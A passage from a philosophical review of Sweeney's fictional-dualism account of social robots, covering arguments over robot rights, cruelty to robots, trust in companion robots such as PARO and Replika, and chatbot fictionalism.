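Millions of people, including children, watch boxers injure each other on television. Sweeney argues that if viewers' distress were enough to ban violence towards robots, it should be enough to ban boxing. This is a good reply to the argument about onlookers, but a weaker one to the worry about habits. She suggests that sport and video games may be harmless, or even beneficial, because they confine aggression to a restricted setting, but kicking a robot at home has no such restrictions. She also raises the possibility that robots could provide a safe outlet for aggression.

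Finally, Sweeney considers whether robots could become a training ground for violence. For video games, she borrows Marcus Schulzke's reply that mastering *Guitar Hero*, which is played on a plastic guitar, doesn't teach anyone to play a real one. She admits that this works less well for robots, because kicking a robot is physically much like kicking a person. But a robot has no sweat, warmth or soft flesh, so she thinks fighting one would feel more like fighting a standard lamp. She accepts that better design could remove this difference. Her main reply is that smashing robots doesn't prepare anyone to overcome the emotional hurdle of hurting a living thing.

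This is hard to reconcile with the evidence in her first article. The people who refused to hit their Pleos faced an emotional hurdle that nobody faces with a lamp. Someone who smashed Pleos every day would presumably get some practice at overriding pity.

Flattery defends the Kantian argument along these lines. He responds directly to Sweeney's point that people don't believe robots feel pain, arguing that our moral reactions depend more on how something behaves than on what we believe about it. In 2015, for example, the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicks Spot, a robot dog, which scrambles to stay upright. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, though nobody thought Spot could suffer. Flattery worries that people who regularly suppress such reactions will weaken them, and that they need the same reactions when dealing with humans.

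Sweeney can't easily reject the first half of this reply, since she also thinks that people feel for robots they know to be unfeeling. The second half is more doubtful, because the studies and stories Flattery cites show that people have these reactions but not that ignoring the reactions weakens them. People might instead learn to ignore robots in particular.

Flattery also answers Sweeney on video games and animal abuse. He grants that research hasn't shown conclusively that violent games cause real violence, but says no ethics board would approve the experiment that could show it, which would involve giving players the means to assault someone and waiting to see if they do. He cites a 2020 resolution of the American Psychological Association, which reports an association between violent games and more aggression and less empathy. He thinks cruelty to animals is a closer parallel, because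 animals and robots both have bodies. He accepts that nobody has established which way the causation runs there, but argues that even if some underlying trait explains both kinds of cruelty, abusing animals may strengthen that trait.

Flattery says almost nothing about fictional dualism itself. In a footnote, he calls it an interesting alternative account and observes that its central claims are empirical, although Sweeney doesn't discuss this. That seems fair, since psychologists could test, for instance, whether reminding people that a robot's character is imaginary makes them more willing to hit it, and whether they are then harsher with other people.

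Flattery knows of no study that shows a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating people. The disagreement is therefore partly about who has to provide the evidence. Sweeney, who quotes John Stuart Mill on liberty, thinks that people who want to restrict what others do must provide it. She seems to have the better case on legislation. Flattery himself points out that lawmakers who banned everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly would have to ban a third beer and perhaps police work. But a person deciding whether to torture a Pleo doesn't need proof of harm to think that it might be bad for him.

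### What would rights do to PARO?

Sweeney also has a practical argument against giving robots rights. PARO is useful because it comforts people who can't look after a living thing. If it had the rights of a living thing, someone would have to check that nobody was abusing it. She thinks this would probably make PARO useless for its purpose, and would also burden a part of healthcare that urgently needs innovation.

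This argument is persuasive against full animal-style rights. It would be absurd to investigate a confused woman for cruelty because she threw PARO across the room. The argument is less persuasive against a narrow rule, such as a ban on torturing lifelike robots for fun, which would hardly affect a care home. It also can't show that a robot has no claim to protection, because it only shows that protecting robots would be inconvenient. If PARO could suffer, that inconvenience would not be enough to decide whether it had a claim.

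Property law already stops a visitor from smashing the care home's robot seal. The protections Flattery has in mind would also stop owners from abusing their own robots, as cruelty laws do with animals. But he raises the difficulty that, if lifelike robots put people's moral habits at risk, the simplest way to protect those habits is to make fewer such robots. This may worry Sweeney more than robot rights do. Flattery concludes that designers should minimise the appearance of sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) unless they have a good enough reason not to. He mentions healthcare as a possible exception, and PARO might well qualify. Still, his defence of the argument for robot rights ends up close to Bryson's design advice, which Sweeney rejects.

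### The relational reply

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would object to the premise of Sweeney's argument that inner properties decide moral status. Calling the robot's character "fictional" already assumes that the facts about the machine matter more than the part it plays in someone's life.

Sweeney could reply that people have relationships of a sort with fictional characters too. Readers may think about Anna Karenina for years, but nobody concludes that she has moral status. A relational theorist needs to explain why a robot is different. The obvious answer is that a robot responds to people, but many robots respond as they do because a company wanted customers to grow fond of them.

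*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) develops this worry, mainly for the moral status of human beings. People often make mistakes in how they relate morally to others, and social AI makes such mistakes more likely because its designers intend it to evoke moral responses. The article argues that if we can't take these interactions at face value, we need some further standard for telling which relationships properly confer moral status. This is a serious problem for the relational view, at least for PARO. It applies less to the Roomba, because no one planned for its owners to grow fond of it.

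The article doesn't vindicate Sweeney, however, because it holds that social AI also causes problems for accounts that base people's moral status on their traits. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, likewise find shortcomings in both approaches.

Coeckelbergh has a more modest argument that doesn't require Sweeney to give up her appeal to inner properties. He suggests that a robot can have *indirect* moral standing from its value to people, for example as a partner in play. Suppose a child is playing happily with a dog. Whatever the dog's own moral status, the child's enjoyment is a sufficient reason not to harm the dog. The same holds for a robot, provided the game is a good one, whether or not the robot's feelings are an illusion.

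Fictional dualism does not rebut this argument and may even support it. If the game is to give the robot a character, someone who smashes the robot spoils make-believe that the child valued. Sweeney could accept this without conceding much, because the wrong is to the child and the reason not to smash the robot lasts only as long as somebody wants to play. The same reason would apply to an ordinary teddy bear. Coeckelbergh accepts that his arguments extend to teddy bears, but he thinks interactive robots will usually have more of this standing because they engage people more.

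## Does the model extend to trust, love and chatbots?

People confide in robots and rely on them, and also pity them. Sweeney's *Trusting social robots* (2022) applies fictional dualism to the question of when people should trust them.

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Someone cleaning the gutters relies on a ladder, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed if the ladder gave way. On most accounts, trusting someone involves expecting something like a commitment from them, or gratitude, or some regard for one's interests. Neither a ladder nor a robot can offer any of these, so some philosophers conclude that nobody can properly trust an AI system.

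Sweeney thinks people do trust robots. Her main evidence is a study of people over 50 who had a robot rabbit at home. One participant told the rabbit that she couldn't talk for long because her son was coming, and others missed it when the study ended. These remarks show affection more clearly than trust. Only one of the remarks she quotes mentions trust, and the speaker trusted the robot only "when it believed me".

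Coeckelbergh's explanation is that people trust robots that appear trustworthy, and that robots appear trustworthy if they play the social game well. Sweeney accepts this as an account of how people come to trust robots, but not as a reason why they should. She sets out the worry as an argument with five premises:

1. Social interactions with robots lead people to trust them.
2. This happens because designers make robots mimic the behaviour that leads people to trust each other.
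3. In humans, such behaviour is fairly reliable evidence of a cooperative attitude.
4. In robots, it is no evidence of a cooperative attitude.
5. People who trust robots are assuming, wrongly, that it is sufficient evidence of one.

The conclusion is that nobody is warranted in trusting a social robot. Sweeney avoids it by rejecting the fifth premise. She contrasts robot owners with Wiley, a five-year-old in a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Tallant. Wiley's sister tricks him into thinking that his blackboard is communicating with him, and he comes to trust, blame and resent it as if it were a person. Tallant says that Wiley can trust the blackboard but shouldn't, because it has no agency. Sweeney says that robot owners, unlike Wiley, know on brief reflection that the robot's friendliness is a façade, and willingly go along with it.

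This clears the owners of an error but doesn't give them a reason to trust the robot. Sweeney imagines having a PARO called Snowy, who makes her laugh and seems to care about her health. Snowy would behave the same way if the manufacturer had fitted a device that recorded private conversations for sale to a marketing company. A robot feels no inner tension that might give it away. So trust in Snowy has to rest on a separate judgement that PARO is reliable as a product, meaning that it does what its makers advertise and doesn't secretly do other things. Any evidence against the product, or even against the company, should undermine trust in the character.

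This is sensible advice, but I'm not sure that what remains is trust in the robot. An owner who learned about the recordings would probably feel betrayed by the company, which can make commitments and break them. It may be simpler to say that she relies on the machine, trusts its makers and is fond of Snowy. Sweeney's remedy fits this description, since she wants manufacturers to be open about everything their robots can do. She also seems undecided about how much owners must do for themselves, because she says both that they implicitly assume reliability and that they should regularly assess it. Few people could assess the software in a robot seal. A patient with dementia who thinks the seal is alive is in much the same position as Wiley.

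### Inga and Otto

Sweeney set aside robots that people love in her 2021 article and returned to them in 2023, in a reply to Mamak, who thinks criminal law should protect such robots from attack. To make his case, Mamak uses a story about a woman called Inga, who has lived for 40 years with a robot, Otto. She treats him as her partner, though she knows he has no inner life. A guest kicks Otto to pieces in front of her, and nobody can rebuild him. The police conclude that Otto was scrap metal and that no crime took place.

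Mamak bases the protection he proposes for Otto on Inga's attachment, so it would end if she died. He does not claim that Otto has moral status. He argues that criminal law already protects relationships in similar ways. Polish law punishes people who offend believers by publicly profaning an object of worship, without requiring a court to establish that a god exists. It also allows close relatives, including unmarried partners, to refuse to testify against each other.

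Sweeney agrees that Inga's loss is devastating, but denies that love can be the basis for protective rights. Suppose Inga had instead devoted her life to writing a book, and an acquaintance called Tristan destroyed the manuscript to hurt her. This would be vile, but it wouldn't persuade us that criminal law should give beloved manuscripts special protection. Love can justify favoring one of two beings with equal moral standing, so a woman may save her own dog before a stranger's dog, but not before a drowning child, even if nobody loves the child.

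Sweeney also objects that protecting only beloved robots would be unfair to the unloved ones. This is odd, because on her view an unloved robot has no interests and nobody can be unfair to it. Her better reason is that law develops by analogy. If courts gave robots extra protection because somebody loved them, they might begin to do the same for people and animals, and unloved people and animals really could suffer.

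Sweeney thinks society should recognize Inga's grief and treat her loss as a bereavement, rather than give Otto rights. Psychologists call grief that others don't accept as legitimate "disenfranchised grief", and people have experienced it after losing a same-sex partner or a pet. A friend who offers to buy Inga a newer model would make her suffering worse.

She also suggests that destroying Otto could be a hate crime. In this version of the story, Tristan destroys Otto because Inga's love for a robot disgusts and angers him. If the law came to recognise people who love robots as a minority needing protection, his prejudice could make the act a hate crime. The victim would be Inga, whose property he destroyed, and Otto would still have no rights.

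This proposal is ingenious but doesn't fully answer Mamak, who gives the guest in his story no motive for misbehaving. If the guest was drunk and had nothing against people who love robots, Sweeney's proposal would let Inga claim only for damage to her property.

It is also unclear how this fits with the 2021 article, where Sweeney wrote that emotional reactions to fiction "do not follow through with real life consequences". She can avoid outright contradiction, because she was discussing rights for the object of the emotion, and every consequence she now proposes is for Inga's benefit. A hate crime law would also respond to Tristan's prejudice, not directly to Inga's love. But the earlier article also described distress at fiction as less significant, both personally and socially, and this can't be true of Inga's distress. She has lost the habits and company of 40 years, unlike a reader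 upset by Anna Karenina's death, and the comparison with fiction doesn't account for that loss. The 2023 paper makes its case without fictional dualism, and needs only the assumption that Otto himself has no moral standing.

Sweeney's book *Social Robots* came out that December. In it she discusses the conditions for trust and offers a way to tell social robots apart as distinct persons even when they share a collective mind. Fictional dualism seems well suited to this, since users could give different characters to robots that run on a single system, although "persons" is a strong word for fictional characters. Nyholm and Coeckelbergh, both of whom she had argued against, wrote endorsements for the book. Nyholm calls the theory compelling, and Coeckelbergh recommends the book without saying that he agrees with it. No journal seems to have reviewed it.

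### What does a chatbot do between conversations?

In 2024 two philosophers at the University of Exeter extended the fictionalist approach to chatbots and digital assistants, which have no bodies. They credit Sweeney with helping to explain people's attachment to robots without dismissing it as irrational or delusional. Like her, they think users engage in make-believe, though often without consciously imagining anything.

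As their main addition, the Exeter philosophers propose that people imagine chatbots as having lives between conversations, or soon will, much as they do with fictional characters. A film shows only parts of a character's life, and the audience fills in the rest. Sitcom viewers assume that the characters have been changing jobs and going on holiday since the last episode, and may wonder during the week how they are getting on. The more a user imagines a chatbot's life in this way, the more emotion the user is likely to invest in it. The philosophers expect this to become more common as chatbots learn new things and run errands out of sight.

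*Deco* (2026) offers a little evidence about the imagined life, though not about the emotion. It describes a system that turns cherished objects, such as soft toys, into AI companions. Each companion's diary recounts events that its owner didn't witness, which one participant likened to life in a parallel universe. But a companion based on a bag reported that it was protecting its owner's earphones, which suited a bag but didn't suggest much of a life. Six of the 25 participants thought that the baseline version had more of "its own life".

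The Exeter philosophers' best example is Replika, a chatbot companion app. After a ruling about the risk of exposing children to sexual content, the company disabled the chatbot's erotic features, and users found that their companions had turned cold overnight. One compared it to having a partner who had been lobotomised. The company later let existing users return to the earlier version. One of them, a married man who called his companion Lily Rose, was delighted but feared that later versions would make her obsolete. He said he was waiting to see what happened "because ultimately it's about her".

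These users talked with their Replikas about past experiences and shared plans for the future, which fits the idea that attachment grows with an imagined life over time. The case also shows a risk that Sweeney's discussion of trust didn't cover. She worried that a company might change the product while the character stayed the same, but when Replika's company changed the product, the character changed too, which can't happen with a child's teddy.

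### Roberts on talkative AI

Tom Roberts, one of the two Exeter philosophers, develops the approach in a 2026 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. He proposes that people who talk to a chatbot often make believe that it has a mind. In the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he calls his opponents realists. They take a chatbot's fluency as evidence that it has thoughts and other mental states. Roberts objects that emotion, perception and the sense of one's own bodily condition seem closely connected to having a living body, and that it is hard to see how a digital system could have them.

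This fiction is interactive, unlike a novel. The user and the system construct it together, the user is part of the story, and the story mixes the imaginary with the real. The abstract does not mention Sweeney, but the 2024 paper discusses her model at some length, so her influence on this line of work is clear enough.

According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts thinks his account explains why people have few qualms about switching chatbots off or wiping their memories, and why they don't worry that a chatbot is bored when nobody is talking to it. This would help Sweeney's case, since it suggests that users remember that nobody is there. But Replika's users were upset by a change to their companions. Many may have been grieving for their own loss, which is compatible with Roberts's view, but the man who worried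 about Lily Rose's future seems to have been worrying about *her*. Perhaps devoted Replika users are unusual among chatbot users, as the Roomba owners on that online forum were among vacuum cleaner owners.

Roberts also warns that chatbots talk about politics and current affairs, and that a friendly but unreliable one may persuade people of false or unethical views. Toggling doesn't solve this problem. Unlike James Bond, a chatbot can give its audience political advice, and a user can remember that it has no feelings and still believe what it says about an election.

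Some users may also forget that they are pretending. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that false beliefs, distorted memories and delusional thinking can emerge through people's interactions with AI. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) makes a broader objection. It accepts that comparing chatbots to interactive fiction is illuminating, but denies that the comparison resolves ethical concerns about chatbots that seem to care, including concerns about emotional dependency and exploitation. That seems right to me, because Inga depended on Otto even though she knew he had no inner life.

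### Who writes the character?

A Roomba's owner invents nearly all of its character, but a chatbot produces its own jokes, opinions and declarations of affection. Its user doesn't invent these, just as a reader doesn't invent Anna Karenina's conversation. This moves the user towards passive engagement, as Smooth's scripted lines do, but what a chatbot says depends on what the user has said to it.

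The user still imagines that somebody means the words, and perhaps that this somebody has a life between conversations. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives the user's imagination an even larger role, arguing that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only within a game of make-believe. *Deco* likewise found that basing a companion on a cherished object could amplify the owner's imagination but not replace it.

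Sweeney's argument about rights may still hold even if the user contributes only the belief or pretence that somebody is there, because a chatbot's claim to moral consideration would depend on whether it has feelings, not on whether it can make jokes. But Roberts's word "co-constructed" describes the overlay better than Sweeney's "projected". The Exeter philosophers also suggest that companies may owe a special duty of care to users who have come to depend on these characters, for example after a bereavement.

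Other philosophers argue that the character might have a mind, because people can't efficiently predict how a conversation with a chatbot will go unless they attribute beliefs and desires to the character it presents. On one theory of mind, if attributing mental states to something is essential for predicting it well, then it has those mental states. The theory is controversial, but if it is correct, calling the character fictional is a mistake, even though nobody has found feelings in the hardware. The theory gives little reason to think a Roomba has a mind, since people can easily predict its movements without attributing desires to it.

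### The condition about inner life

In the 2021 article, Sweeney writes that what goes on "inside" a robot "currently" lets people enjoy its company without granting it rights. Sweeney's conclusion about rights therefore holds only if the robot feels nothing, which the model can't establish.

Hardly anyone disputes it for PARO or the Roomba, but people do dispute it for current AI systems, and robots can run the same language models as chatbots. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) critically examines arguments that try to debunk the idea that these models have mental states. It covers mental states of any kind, however, and a system might have beliefs without feeling anything. The blog post *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* (2026) is about consciousness itself. It criticizes an *Atlantic* article in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang denied that AI is conscious, and argues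 that such confidence rests on misunderstandings of the philosophy of mind. It warns that if AI systems are conscious and people deny it, people might mistreat huge numbers of them.

That warning justifies caution but isn't evidence that any chatbot feels something. Roberts's argument about the body gives Sweeney some support, though it might need developing to cover a robot that has sensors and limbs and moves around. He could reply that a robot's body still isn't a living one. But the dispute matters for toggling, because reminding oneself that a robot is only an object doesn't help someone who isn't sure whether the object can feel.

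### Who has taken up the model?

The Exeter philosophers are the clearest adopters. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, an empirical study of love, resentment and guilt towards AI companions, also applies the model by name. It uses Sweeney's distinction between artefact and character to make sense of users' ambivalence, and finds it helpful for interpreting some of the results. One user, Tim, described his relationship with his companion with some ironic distance, which may mean he didn't intend everything literally. The study uses the distinction slightly differently from Sweeney, tracing people's ambivalence to friction between the two aspects of a robot, whereas she presents both aspects as something to embrace.

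Few critics have addressed fictional dualism directly. Flattery argues against Sweeney's case about indirect harms, not her fictional dualism. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* criticizes fictionalists about chatbots as a group. Clark and Fischer's critics raised some of the hardest problems for Sweeney's view, but they were responding to Clark and Fischer's theory.
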